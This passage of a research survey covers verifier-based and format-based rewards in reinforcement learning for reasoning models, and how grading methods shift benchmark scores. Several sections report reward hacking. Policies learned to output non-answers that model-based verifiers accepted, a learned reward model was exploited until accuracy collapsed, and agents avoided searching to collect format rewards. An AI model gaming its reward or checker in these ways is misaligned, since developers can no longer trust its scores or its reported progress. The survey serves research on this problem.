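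The team also trained on WebInstruct-Verified, the general science dataset on which Math-Verify recognises fewer than half of the correct answers. It tested the trained models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. The untrained model scored 36.4%, the policy trained with rules 41.4%, and the policy trained with the hybrid 45.0%. Here, training with rules achieved only 58% of the hybrid's improvement. This is consistent with the much higher false-negative rate on this dataset, although the 3.6-point gap between the two policies is a difference of seven questions.

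### Training on questions that the rules get wrong

Xu and colleagues looked for a larger effect by training on 5,000 hard Big-Math questions for which the checker was already known to produce false negatives. On a similar selection, Prime Verifier wrongly rejected about 20% of all rollouts on average. The number of questions that lost all their correct rollouts this way was highest early in training.

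TinyV, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, rechecks answers that the rule-based checker has rejected. It was fine-tuned on 159,000 examples, half of them correct answers and half wrong ones. It takes the question, the reference answer and the rejected answer, and outputs only "True" or "False".

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B, rules | Qwen2.5-7B, with TinyV | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rules | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with TinyV |
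|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.6% | 68.7% | 62.7% | 69.1% |
| MATH-500 | 72.4% | 73.4% | 79.8% | 80.8% |
| AMC | 44.6% | 43.4% | 48.2% | 53.0% |
| OlympiadBench | 31.7% | 32.4% | 38.0% | 37.0% |
| Mean | 51.8% | 54.5% | 57.2% | 60.0% |

Most of the gain comes from the first row, HardVerify-Math, which is the team's own set of 250 questions on which Prime Verifier had rejected a correct answer. Without that row, the mean gain falls from 2.6 points to 0.2 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 2.8 to 1.6 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The 1.6-point gain depends on the AMC score, where the difference is four questions out of 83.

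A language model graded HardVerify-Math for both policies, so rigid grading does not explain the ten-point gain on that test. But the team chose both the training and test questions for being hard to check, so an ordinary dataset should show a smaller effect. The other three rows may understate the gain, because Prime Verifier graded those tests and a policy trained with TinyV can earn rewards for forms of answer that Prime Verifier marks wrong.

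Researchers at Meta and the University of Wisconsin–Madison ran a cleaner comparison in *Hybrid Reinforcement*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base separately on 2,000 questions that were easy for a rule-based checker to grade and 2,000 that were hard. For each set they compared several rewards, including 1-or-0 scores from two model-based verifiers. The table shows mean accuracy on four ordinary mathematics tests, graded by rules, and on two sets of hard-to-check questions, graded by GPT-4o.

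| Reward during training | Easy-to-check training: ordinary tests | Easy-to-check training: hard-to-check tests | Hard-to-check training: ordinary tests | Hard-to-check training: hard-to-check tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 58.3% | 57.1% | 47.4% | 54.2% |
| general-verifier | 58.6% | 58.4% | 53.8% | 54.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as verifier | 58.1% | 62.5% | 55.6% | 54.5% |
| HERO (rules plus a learned score) | 62.0% | 66.3% | 56.8% | 56.5% |

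Before reinforcement learning, the model scored 48.2% on the ordinary tests and 47.1% on the hard-to-check ones.

On the ordinary tests, replacing the rules with a model made no difference when the training questions were easy to check. When they were hard to check, it was worth 6 to 8 points. This is the pattern to expect if false negatives are the cause. Training on the hard-to-check questions with rules left the ordinary score slightly below its starting point. (The paper's discussion presents the 47.4% as a result on hard-to-check tests, but in its results table it belongs to the ordinary ones.)

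In the same experiment, after training on hard-to-check questions, the policies trained with the rules and with the two verifiers scored almost the same on the hard-to-check tests. This is puzzling because TinyV made nearly all of its difference on those tests. One possible explanation is that the policy trained with rules changed how it wrote answers. Its score on Minerva fell from 39.1% to 28.7%, and a rule-based grader would count a change of notation as a loss of accuracy, while GPT-4o would not.

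The label "hard to check" is also loose. The team generated a solution to each candidate question and put the question in this set if the answer failed the check. An answer can fail because it is wrong, so the set must include questions that are merely difficult. This doesn't affect the comparison between rewards on the same questions, but it makes the set a poor guide to how common hard-to-check questions are.

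### Ranking the rejected answers

Unlike a hybrid verifier, HERO, the method in the last row, never overturns a rejection. A reward model scores every response, and HERO rescales the scores into two narrow bands. In training on hard-to-check questions, accepted responses received rewards between 0.9 and 1.1, and rejected ones between −0.1 and 0.1. A correct answer that the rules reject therefore always receives a lower reward than an accepted one.

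This small difference can still matter because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose the rules reject all eight rollouts in a group, although one is correct. With rules alone, the group gives no training signal. If the reward model ranks the correct rollout first and the other seven equal last, the rewards are 0.1 and −0.1. The correct rollout then gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as it would get with a perfect checker. If the reward model ranks a wrong answer first, that answer gets the +2.65.

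Suppose instead that the rules accept one correct rollout and reject another. With rules alone, the rejected rollout gets an advantage of −0.38. With HERO, the rejected rollout gets +0.15 if the reward model again ranks the responses well, so training no longer pushes the policy away from it.

HERO beat rules alone by 9.4 points on the ordinary tests after training on hard-to-check questions, but it also won by 3.7 points after training on easy-to-check ones, where the rules work well. So part of its advantage comes from something other than repairing false negatives, such as ranking wrong answers by how close they are to correct. The two bands also matter. When the team instead added the rule-based reward and the learned score in fixed proportions, the policy did no better on the ordinary tests than with rules alone, apart from a 0.4-point gain in one of three settings.

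### A much better classifier and a slightly better reward

In *xVerify*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) built verifiers that judge stored responses far more accurately than rules do. They fine-tuned 14 models on about 43,000 labelled examples. To make the models tolerant of differences in notation, they rewrote answers in several equivalent forms and used more than 1,000 variations of the sentence that states the final answer. All 14 models scored above 95% overall accuracy on both of the team's test sets.

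Gupta and Joshi report that xVerify beat Math-Verify by only 0.8 points when used as a reward. They also report that a policy trained with Math-Verify learned to append a box to its answers so that the checker could find them. This probably explains much of why the difference was so small. Many of the stored responses came from prompts that set no answer format, and a rule-based checker does badly on those. During training, a policy adapts its format to the checker, so the checker's weakness at finding answers matters much less.

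Developers can also correct the training updates without changing the checker's verdicts. In a method by Cai and colleagues, which Gupta and Joshi describe, a small verifier rechecks about 10% of the answers the rules reject to estimate the false-negative rate, and the training algorithm adjusts for it. With planted format errors, this raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real checkers, corrections of this kind gained only 1.2 to 2.8 points over a rule-based reward.

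### The case for keeping the rules

A model-based verifier can be less accurate than the rules it replaces. Gupta and Joshi cite one that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers on MATH-500 and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. Its Youden's J is 0.50, compared with 0.90 for the rule-based checker on the same test. Replacing the rules with this verifier would weaken the reward signal even if the policy never learned to exploit the verifier.

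*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* shows how much the choice of verifier model can matter. Qwen3 8B learned to write Python programs, with a language model predicting whether each program would pass its unit tests instead of running them. Qwen3 8B started at 0.487, and its best score was 0.900 with real tests, 0.871 with a verifier of 30 billion parameters and 0.704 with one of 4 billion. Each verifier had only one run, and the two differed in both the number and kinds of mistakes they made.

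The greater danger is that the policy learns to produce wrong answers that the verifier accepts. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the small model from their first hybrid on about 20,000 examples of good judgements. On stored answers that Math-Verify had rejected, this raised the model's average precision from 68% to 73% and its recall from 49% to 62%. They then used the fine-tuned model as a reward on three datasets and had GPT-4o regrade samples of the policy's responses throughout training.

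| Training data (test) | Rules only | Hybrid with the fine-tuned verifier | Reward departs from GPT-4o's grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR (six mathematics tests) | 55.0% | 55.6% | After about 450 steps |
| Skywork-OR1 (six mathematics tests) | 58.7% | 55.5% | After about 400 steps |
| WebInstruct-Verified (GPQA-Diamond) | 41.4% | 35.9% | After about 200 steps |

In each case the reward kept rising while GPT-4o's grades did not. The policy had found responses that the verifier accepted even though they contained no real answer. Training on DeepScaleR eventually collapsed. The table understates the damage because it gives the best checkpoint of each run. Even at its best checkpoint, the science policy scored below the untrained model's 36.4%.

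Accuracy on stored responses didn't reveal this, because those responses are genuine attempts at the questions. A policy in training produces thousands of new responses at every step, and GRPO reinforces whatever earns a reward. A verifier that judges genuine answers very well can still accept a kind of non-answer that was missing from its test set. The hybrid design doesn't prevent this, because when the rules correctly reject a non-answer, the system passes it to the verifier model, which can overturn the rejection.

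Gupta and Joshi report the same failure with another model judge, where training collapsed in 5 of 10 runs on MATH problems. Training that judge further on the responses it had wrongly accepted prevented the collapses. But a new search found other inputs that the retrained judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

Learned scores carry a similar risk. When a policy in *Hybrid Reinforcement* was trained on hard-to-check questions with the reward model alone, its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100, while its average reward climbed steeply. The same reward model caused no collapse on easy-to-check questions. Using a learned reward alone is therefore most dangerous on the questions where the rules are least useful, which is a good reason for HERO to give the rules priority over the learned score.

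### Verifiers that give only a verdict

Some model-based verifiers resist exploitation. Huang and colleagues distinguish verifiers that write out their reasoning before judging from those, like xVerify, that output only a verdict. They paired 471 DeepScaleR questions with 13 kinds of non-answer and counted how often each verifier accepted them. For each of the six kinds in their main results, the larger of two xVerify models accepted at most 1.1% of the non-answers. Huang and colleagues' own fine-tuned verifier accepted up to 35%, and general-verifier up to 28.5%.

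They then trained a policy with that xVerify model as the second check. Its average reward stayed within 0.004 of the reward based on GPT-4o's grades, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose to 21.7% and did not collapse late in training. The policies in their first table reached 15.3% with rules and 20.4% with the untrained hybrid. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so these results are stronger evidence that the verifier was stable than that it was better than the alternatives.

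Huang and colleagues suggest that a policy can more easily manipulate a verifier that writes out its reasoning, because misleading text in the response can steer that reasoning and so change the verdict. This is plausible, but xVerify and the verifier that failed also learned from different data. xVerify's training examples came from 15 models and 17 benchmarks, while the other verifier's came from 1,000 questions in a single dataset. Size is a less likely explanation, since an xVerify model with 0.5 billion parameters was just as hard to fool.

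A verifier that can be fooled in such a test won't necessarily be exploited in training. The untrained small model accepted more than 20% of four kinds of non-answer, yet the policy trained with it showed no sign of exploiting this. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policies were too weak to find the flaw, in which case a stronger policy might exploit the same verifier.

Verdict-only verifiers are also faster. TinyV added 6% to the time of a training step. Xu and colleagues found that a version that reasons first produced a policy of similar accuracy, but training took 53.7 hours instead of 18.7. Their results show no collapse, although Gupta and Joshi point out that Xu and colleagues don't report how often TinyV accepts wrong answers. Specialised verifiers can also bring back some of the original problem. Li and colleagues found that, on expert-level science questions, these verifiers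 tend to miss valid variants of an answer.

DeepSeek used only rules to check answers when it trained R1-Zero, while ByteDance used a reasoning model for Seed1.5-Thinking, according to Xu and colleagues. Huang and colleagues advise preferring verifiers that give only a verdict, but larger reasoning models may be safer than the small ones that failed in Huang and colleagues' training runs. In their tests, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters accepted at most 7% of each of the six kinds of non-answer. They also found that some large models were not safer, especially those specialised in mathematics.

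### How far to trust gains of two or three points

Most of these comparisons are between two single training runs, so chance could explain much of any one result. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, the best scores of four Qwen3 8B runs with identical, error-free rewards had a standard deviation of 1.0 point. If mathematics runs vary about as much, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, and a gain of 2.3 points is suggestive but not conclusive.

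In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, HERO multiplies all the rewards for a question by a weight that depends on how much the reward model's scores vary. The run with this weighting scored 3.8 points higher on HardVerify-Math than the run without it. But standard GRPO divides by the rewards' standard deviation, which cancels the weight. If the code follows the printed formula, most or all of the difference is noise, and the comparison unintentionally measures how much scores vary by chance.

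The evidence that repairing the reward helps is stronger than the evidence for how much it helps. The policy with the repaired reward had the higher mean score in both TinyV comparisons, in the xVerify comparison, and in the runs by Huang and colleagues that showed no signs of exploitation. Selection may have contributed to these results, since the TinyV and xVerify teams tested their own products, and Huang and colleagues reported the best checkpoint of each run. But selection doesn't easily explain why replacing the rules helped on ordinary tests only after training on questions that the rules handle badly.

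Nearly all of this evidence comes from Qwen models. The main exception is OctoThinker-8B, a model derived from Meta's Llama. *Hybrid Reinforcement* also trained this model. After training on hard-to-check questions, it scored 34.6% on ordinary tests when the rewards came from rules and 41.0% when they came from HERO. After training on easy-to-check questions, the scores were 37.6% and 40.1%. The benefit was again larger where the rules were weaker, though HERO does more than correct false negatives.

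The starting model may also have seen the test questions before, a particular concern for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500. Both policies in a comparison start from the same model, so this exposure doesn't obviously favour either checker. But it could hide a real difference between them, because a policy that has memorised an answer can produce it regardless of the reward used in training.

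## Rewards and penalties for answer format alone

A policy trained with an answer-matching checker learns to find the right answer and to write it in a format the checker can parse, so its test score reflects both. To separate the two effects, some researchers have rewarded format alone. Others have added a format reward to an ordinary correctness reward and compared the results.

### A reward for any boxed answer

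Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on DeepScaleR questions. In one run, every response with something inside `\boxed{}` earned a reward of 1, whether the answer was right or wrong. Other runs used rewards that differed in how they related to the answer's correctness.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
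| The model's own most common answer before training | 27.1 points |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| Chance, with a probability of one half | 21.4 points |
| Any boxed answer | 13.8 points |

The box reward produced a little under half the gain of the true reward. A random reward, which carries no information about format, produced a larger gain than the box reward, so these results don't show that format accounts for half of what the true reward taught. The box reward may have done less because it stops varying once all the responses to a question contain a box. They all earn 1, and the policy has nothing left to learn from them. Random rewards keep varying throughout training.

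False negatives may have inflated the gain from training on wrong answers. Shao and colleagues took the model's most common answer to each question and kept the incorrect ones. If a checker selected these, some were probably correct but written differently. After Zhu and Kang removed such answers from a similar set, training on the rest did no better than a box reward.

Shao and colleagues trace much of the improvement to a habit the model already had. Before training, the model reasoned in Python code, which it could not run, in 65% of its MATH-500 responses. Those responses were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. Training with any of the uninformative rewards raised the share with code to about 90% or more. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, a rise from 65% to 90% would have added about 8 percentage points to overall accuracy, more than half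 of the gain from the box reward. The real contribution could be smaller, since the model may use code mostly on questions suited to code.

The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models also improved with the box reward. Models from other families mostly gained little or got worse when the reward was uninformative, and the two OLMo2 models made significant gains only with the true reward. The models weren't tested under quite the same conditions, because Shao and colleagues gave the Qwen2.5-Math models a system prompt that asks for a box and gave the other models no prompt. A model that never writes a box earns 0 every time and learns nothing from this reward. But the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved without a prompt, so the prompt can't be the whole explanation.

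The gains also depended on the test. On AIME 2024, the box reward added 10.3 points and the true reward added 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than all of the models' training data, the true reward was clearly ahead, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Each test has only 30 questions, but this difference would be expected if some of the AIME 2024 gains came from questions the model had already seen.

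### Responses that never reached an answer

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, studied a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Their format reward was 1 whenever the checker could parse a final answer from the response. They trained the model on 1,209 DeepScaleR questions and counted how many test responses contained a box. The table gives accuracy, with the share of boxed responses in brackets.

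| Test | Before training | Format reward only | Correctness reward | Format run's share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 36.0% (60%) | 65.0% (94%) | 73.6% (100%) | 77% |
| AMC 2023 | 28.1% (83%) | 45.9% (94%) | 50.6% (100%) | 79% |
| Minerva Math | 8.1% (59%) | 17.6% (89%) | 32.4% (99%) | 39% |
| AIME 2024 | 6.7% (75%) | 8.3% (83%) | 17.1% (99%) | 15% |
| Mean of six tests | 17.6% (72%) | 28.7% (91%) | 35.9% (99%) | 61% |

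At the start of training, 40% of the MATH-500 responses had no boxed answer. Many of them may have given the right answer somewhere else, and training may only have moved it into the box. To test this, Wang and colleagues took a policy they had trained with a correctness reward on a single question and asked another language model, QwQ-32B, whether each response contained the correct answer anywhere.

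| Training step | Responses with a box | Accuracy by rules | Accuracy by QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.6% | 36.0% | 35.8% |
| 20 | 83.6% | 53.8% | 57.2% |
| 60 | 97.4% | 69.8% | 70.6% |
| 1,860 | 94.2% | 74.0% | 74.6% |

The two scores nearly agree from the beginning, so the untrained model's unboxed responses contained hardly any correct answers for the rules to miss. Many of those responses probably never reached an answer. Wang and colleagues found that about 40% of the model's MATH-500 responses ended in repeated text, which can prevent a final answer. Rewarding parseable answers trains such a model to finish its responses, which helps users but doesn't make its mathematics better.

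We can roughly split the 38-point gain in this run using the counts. If nearly all of the accepted answers were boxed, about 60% of the boxed answers were right at the start. At that accuracy, raising the boxed share from 59.6% to 94.2% would add 21 points, and the other 17 would have to come from better answers. The 21 points attributed to finishing are probably an overestimate, because the model may have been more likely to get stuck on hard questions.

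Repetition could also explain the result for the larger model. Wang and colleagues found it in about 20% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses and measured a starting accuracy of 51.0%. If all the repetitive responses were marked wrong, and ending them properly would make them right as often as the rest, fixing the repetition would raise accuracy by about 13 points. That is close to the 13.8 points that Shao and colleagues gained with the box reward. Python code is a competing explanation, and the published figures don't show how much each contributes. Only about 2% of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's responses were repetitive, and training it for correctness on the same 1,209 questions raised its MATH-500 score by 2.4 points.

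The single training question gives further evidence that the reward didn't have to identify correct answers. It asks for a wind speed, which works out at about 12.70, but the reference answer is 12.8. Before training, 57.8% of the model's answers were 12.7 or 12.70, and only 6.3% were 12.8. Training with 12.8 as the reference answer still brought the model to 74.8% on MATH-500, slightly above the 73.4% it reached with 12.7. With 929725, which the model almost never gives as an answer, it reached 64.4%, about the same as with the format reward.

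That last improvement came from another term in the training objective, which encourages varied output. Training with this term alone for 20 steps raised the score from 36.0% to 63.4%. Wang and colleagues suspect that it also works by fixing the format, which is plausible because encouraging variety should discourage repetition.

The models also did much better without any training when Wang and colleagues put the wind question and a worked solution by the model into the prompt. The smaller model scored 59.0% and the larger one 75.4%. The starting scores therefore understate what these models could already do, a criticism others have made of several papers in this field.

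### When a guess pays better than an attempt

Most developers who use a format reward add it to a correctness reward, and the sum can favour the worse of two strategies. Suppose a policy can answer a question immediately, always in the required format, and is right 20% of the time. It can also search for information first. Half of its searches break the format, which ends the attempt without an answer. The other half lead to the right answer 80% of the time. Searching therefore gives the right answer in 40% of attempts, twice as often as answering immediately.

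The table shows the average reward for each strategy when a correct answer is worth 1. The last column shows the average reward for searching if the policy broke the format in only one attempt in ten.

| Format term | Guess | Search, half malformed | Search, one in ten malformed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| +0.1 for correct format | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| +1 for correct format | 1.20 | 0.90 | 1.62 |
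| −1 for broken format | 0.20 | −0.10 | 0.62 |

A format reward of 0.1 leaves searching ahead, but a reward of 1 makes guessing pay better. The two strategies break even at 0.4. In general, let q be the chance that an attempt keeps to the format, a its accuracy when it does, and g the accuracy of a guess. The attempt pays better only if the format reward is smaller than

(qa − g) / (1 − q)

In GRPO, a penalty of 1 for broken format has the same effect as a reward of 1 for correct format. Every response scores 1 higher with the reward than with the penalty, and GRPO removes that difference when it subtracts the group's average.

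The last column shows that even a large format reward does no harm once the policy can follow the format reliably. With a format reward of 1, searching yields a higher average reward than not searching once two thirds of attempts are well formed. But a policy gets better at writing searches only by making them, so a format reward that discourages searching early in training also removes the practice that would have made searching worthwhile.

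A format reward can also create a training signal when a correctness reward gives none. Suppose a group of eight responses contains four correctly formatted but wrong guesses and four malformed searches. With a correctness reward alone, all eight earn 0 and the group has no effect on training. If correct format earns any reward, each guess gets an advantage of +1 and each search gets −1. This helps when a model can't yet write the format, because it can learn the format from responses with wrong answers.

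### Agents that avoided the risk

*FrameThinker* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that answers questions about long videos. The model starts with a few frames and can request more from any part of the video before answering. When the team included a format reward about as large as the accuracy reward, the number of requests fell rapidly early in training. The team's explanation was that an immediate answer, even a random guess, reliably earned the format reward, while a request risked a format error and a reward of zero.

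He and colleagues removed the format reward. They had already fine-tuned the model on 2,392 examples to teach it how to format requests, so it had little left to learn about format. An invalid request also ended the attempt, so the model lost any chance of the accuracy reward even with no separate penalty.

They also tried the reverse, a bonus for making requests whatever the outcome. Training often collapsed, with the model repeating one simple request in a loop. This did not happen when they gave the bonus only if the final answer was right. The same condition would fix the example above. If correct format earns a bonus only when the answer is also correct, searching keeps its two-to-one lead over guessing, however large the bonus.

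In *MEM1*, Zhou, Qu and colleagues (2025) found that a format penalty lowered accuracy. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer two questions at a time by searching repeatedly, keeping only a short running summary between searches. In one version, a response with the wrong tags ended the turn and received a penalty of 1. This version learned faster but finished with a score of 0.466, compared with 0.709 for training on correctness alone. Each pair is worth up to 2 points, so the share of correct answers was about 23% with the penalty and 35% without it.

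The penalised model's responses were also shorter, with a peak length of 515 tokens instead of 640. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the penalty taught the model the required structure quickly but discouraged it from trying other ways of reasoning.

As in *FrameThinker*, malformed output would have failed even without the penalty, because mismatched tags around the answer scored 0. That score alone was enough to discourage searching for a while. In the main run, only about 55% of actions were valid at first. Around step 150, the number of searches dropped sharply while the reward kept rising, and Zhou and colleagues think the model was searching less to avoid format errors. After step 200, the model searched more again and the reward rose faster.

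In the example without a format term, searching beats guessing once 25% of attempts are well formed. A format penalty of 1 raises that threshold to 67%. A policy that would have recovered without the penalty can therefore keep guessing for much longer, or permanently.

### Models that have yet to learn the format

Format rewards have helped most when the starting model couldn't follow the format. Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, trained Qwen2.5 models to answer factual questions with a search engine. The model has to put each query between search tags, or the search doesn't run. The reward depends on a weight λ:

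| | Correct format | Broken format |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct answer** | 1 | 1 − λ |
| **Wrong answer** | λ | 0 |

The team set λ to 0.4 for the 7-billion-parameter models and 0.2 for the others. The next table gives the share of answers that exactly matched a reference answer, averaged over seven test sets, without and with the format reward. It covers base models and models already trained to follow instructions.

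| Size and algorithm | Base model | Instruction-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 3B, PPO | 30.3% → 38.9% | 32.5% → 33.4% |
| 3B, GRPO | 31.2% → 38.2% | 33.6% → 31.9% |
| 7B, PPO | 43.1% → 43.4% | 38.5% → 37.0% |
| 7B, GRPO | 35.0% → 42.0% | 39.6% → 37.8% |
| 14B, PPO | 47.9% → 45.9% | 43.3% → 45.6% |
| 14B, GRPO | 46.2% → 49.1% | 44.6% → 47.1% |

Four of the twelve runs scored lower with the format reward and another two gained less than a point, although Jin and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent.

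The base models gained 4.0 points on average, and the instruction-trained models gained 0.1. That fits Jin and colleagues' explanation that base models are poor at following the instructions for calling the search engine.

The largest gains were on questions that need several searches. With the 3B base model and PPO, accuracy rose by only 2 points on each of three sets of simpler questions. On Bamboogle, a set of questions that require combining facts, it rose from 8.8% to 32.3%.

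In tests with the 7B base model, a small weight λ had no effect, while a very large one sped up learning but lowered final accuracy. When λ is above 0.5, a wrong answer in the correct format gets a higher reward than a correct answer in the wrong format.

The format term lowered the score by about a third in *MEM1* but made almost no difference in Jin's experiments, although both used PPO to train the same 7B base model. The size of the penalty probably explains much of this contrast. Jin's reward still gives 0.6 for a correct answer in a broken format, whereas *MEM1* deducted a full point for a format error. The tasks also differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

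A format reward can't teach a format that the model hardly ever produces. Jin and colleagues also trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model that rarely called the search engine early in training. It reached 34.4% with PPO and collapsed to 10.0% with GRPO. The reasoning model was presumably trained with the format reward, since the Qwen base model's scores in this comparison are the ones it got with that reward.

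In mathematics, even a large format reward can be harmless. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PrAg-PO*, trained models with a mixture of prompts that specified different layouts, such as separate tags for the solution and for a check of it. The maximum format reward was 1, the same as the reward for a correct answer. That ratio is similar to the one that failed in *FrameThinker*, but a policy can add tags to a solution and still use its best method, without attempting anything riskier.

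The rule was also lenient. For a typical layout, each of four required elements earned 0.25 points if it appeared exactly once, regardless of order. A response missing one tag therefore lost 0.25 points but could still earn the full reward for a correct boxed answer.

When Lu and colleagues removed the format rewards but kept the mixed prompts, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was less accurate throughout and training collapsed at about step 1,500. With the rewards, it was still improving after step 2,000. The model trained without them largely did not follow the requested layouts and wrote every solution in the same free style. The format rewards seem to have helped by keeping the responses varied, so a reward for one fixed layout might not bring the same benefit.

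## How answer format changes benchmark scores

A finished model can't adapt its writing to the checker during a benchmark test, as a policy can in training, so every correct answer the checker rejects lowers its score. Researchers can measure this drop by regrading the same responses with a different checker.

### The Open LLM Leaderboard

Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard ranked openly available models on a fixed set of tests. One test, MATH-Hard, had 1,324 problems from the hardest level of the MATH dataset. According to Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025), the prompt showed the model five worked examples, and the model had to end its response as they did, with "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." The checker failed on some correct answers at each of its three stages, which were extracting the answer from that sentence, parsing it with SymPy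 and comparing it with the reference answer.

| Stage | Answer | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | `\boxed{5}` | The response lacked the required sentence, so the checker found no answer |
| Parsing | (−∞, −14) ∪ (−3, ∞) | The checker could not read intervals |
| Comparison | k = 1, compared with 1 | The checker did not treat the two as equal |

In February 2025, Hugging Face replaced this checker with Math-Verify and re-evaluated all 3,751 models that developers had submitted. On average, a model was credited with 61 more correct answers, or 4.66 points. Scores for Qwen models more than doubled. Scores for DeepSeek models almost tripled, because these models usually put their answers in a box, which the old checker ignored. The top 20 on MATH-Hard changed substantially, and NVIDIA's AceMath models took the lead. In the overall ranking, which combined several tests, the top four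 kept their places, but many models rose by 200 places or more.

If every answer the old checker accepted was correct, these ratios mean that it rejected more than half of the Qwen models' correct answers and almost two thirds of the DeepSeek models'. These false-negative rates are far above the roughly 10% that audits of mathematics answers found.

Algebra and prealgebra scores rose most, by 8.27 and 6.93 points on average and by nearly 90 points for some models. Hugging Face attributes this to the many answers in these topics that are sets or matrices, which Math-Verify handles better. That can't explain a gain of 90 points, because almost every answer would have to be a set or a matrix, and Xin found that sets are rare in MATH and similar datasets. The missing closing sentence is a more likely cause of the largest gains.

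The new scores are also inexact. Hugging Face did not report how many of the newly accepted answers were correct, and one of the fixes it lists is accepting 0.333333 for 1/3, which is wrong if the question asks for an exact value. Math-Verify also rejects some correct answers.

In March 2025, Hugging Face staff member burtenshaw announced the leaderboard's retirement, and Hugging Face's *OpenEvals* page now lists it as an archived project that evaluated more than 11,000 models. InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026) describes a successor in which each benchmark dataset can host its own leaderboard and collect results from the models' pages. Scores on such a leaderboard are comparable only if the people who reported them used the same grading method.

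### Multiple-choice questions

In 2023, the Open LLM Leaderboard gave some models much lower scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, than their developers had published, even though a one-letter answer should be easier to grade than a mathematical one. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compared three programs that grade this test.

| Method | LLaMA-65B | Falcon-40B | GPT-NeoX-20B |
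|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the probabilities of the four letters | 63.6% | 55.8% | 26.2% |
| Have the model write a letter | 63.7% | 57.1% | 25.6% |
| Compare the probabilities of the four full answers | 48.8% | 52.7% | 33.3% |

The third method lowered LLaMA-65B's score by about 15 points, placing it behind Falcon-40B, but raised the weakest model's score. The prompts also differed slightly, so the scoring method may not explain the whole difference.

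Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, compared methods of scoring multiple-choice answers with human judgement. They tested eight models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on three benchmarks with four kinds of prompt, and people labelled 1,000 responses. When the prompt restricted the answer format, a search pattern for the chosen letter scored 97.9 out of 100 for agreement with the human labels. Agreement fell to 90.7 when the model could answer freely and to 84.3 when it reasoned step by step. Scoring by probabilities reached 74.7.

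Requiring a model to answer with only a letter makes grading reliable but leaves the model no room to reason, so its score may understate what it can do. Using a language model to extract the answer from a longer response partly avoids this problem. One such extractor, xFinder, reached an agreement of about 95. However, the extractors that Molfese and colleagues tested detected only 1.9% and 10.9% of self-contradictory responses.

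### When the checker finds no answer

Some checkers select an answer for the model when they can't find one in its response. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (Hasan and Lwowski, 2026) examined the grading code of eight benchmarks for models that read images. One of them, MMAD, contains questions about defects in industrial parts. If its checker finds no option letter in a response, it picks the option whose text is most similar to the response, even if the similarity is slight. When a model answered a yes-or-no question with "The object is a nail", the checker counted this as "Yes" and marked it correct.

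Hasan and Lwowski stored five models' responses to 1,670 MMAD questions and changed only how responses without a letter were scored. With guessed letters for those responses, Pixtral-12B scored 65.6% and Llama-3.2-11B scored 74.1%. When those responses counted as wrong, the scores fell to 44.4% and 52.2%. The other three models always gave clear letters, so their scores did not change.

Both the guessing rule and the strict rule misgraded responses without a clear letter. Human readers checked 110 of these responses and found that the models had chosen an option in only 23% of them. The guessing rule marked 72% of the 110 as correct. The strict rule marked them all wrong, although 17% stated the correct answer in words, such as "No." The strict rule was therefore much closer to the correct figure. Pixtral gave no letter in 29% of its responses. If 17% of those were also correct, its true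 score was about 49%.

Even a model that always gives a letter can be hard to grade, because it may mention several options while reasoning before settling on one. One such model's score changed by 9.5 points depending on whether the checker kept the first letter or the last. Of the thirteen grading scripts released with MMAD, eleven keep the last letter and two keep the first.

### Rewording the prompt

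Researchers have often found that rewording a prompt changes a model's score, and concluded that language models are sensitive to wording. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, attribute much of this effect to the scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each, and scored the answers both by conventional methods and with a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, as judge.

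On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's conventional score ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. (The paper gives the range of the judged scores as 17 points, but 12 scores spread that widely would have a standard deviation above 3 points, so the figure should probably be 1.7.)

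The next table shows how consistently the templates ranked the models. A correlation of 1 means that every template produced the same ranking.

| Benchmark | Conventional scoring | Language model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 |

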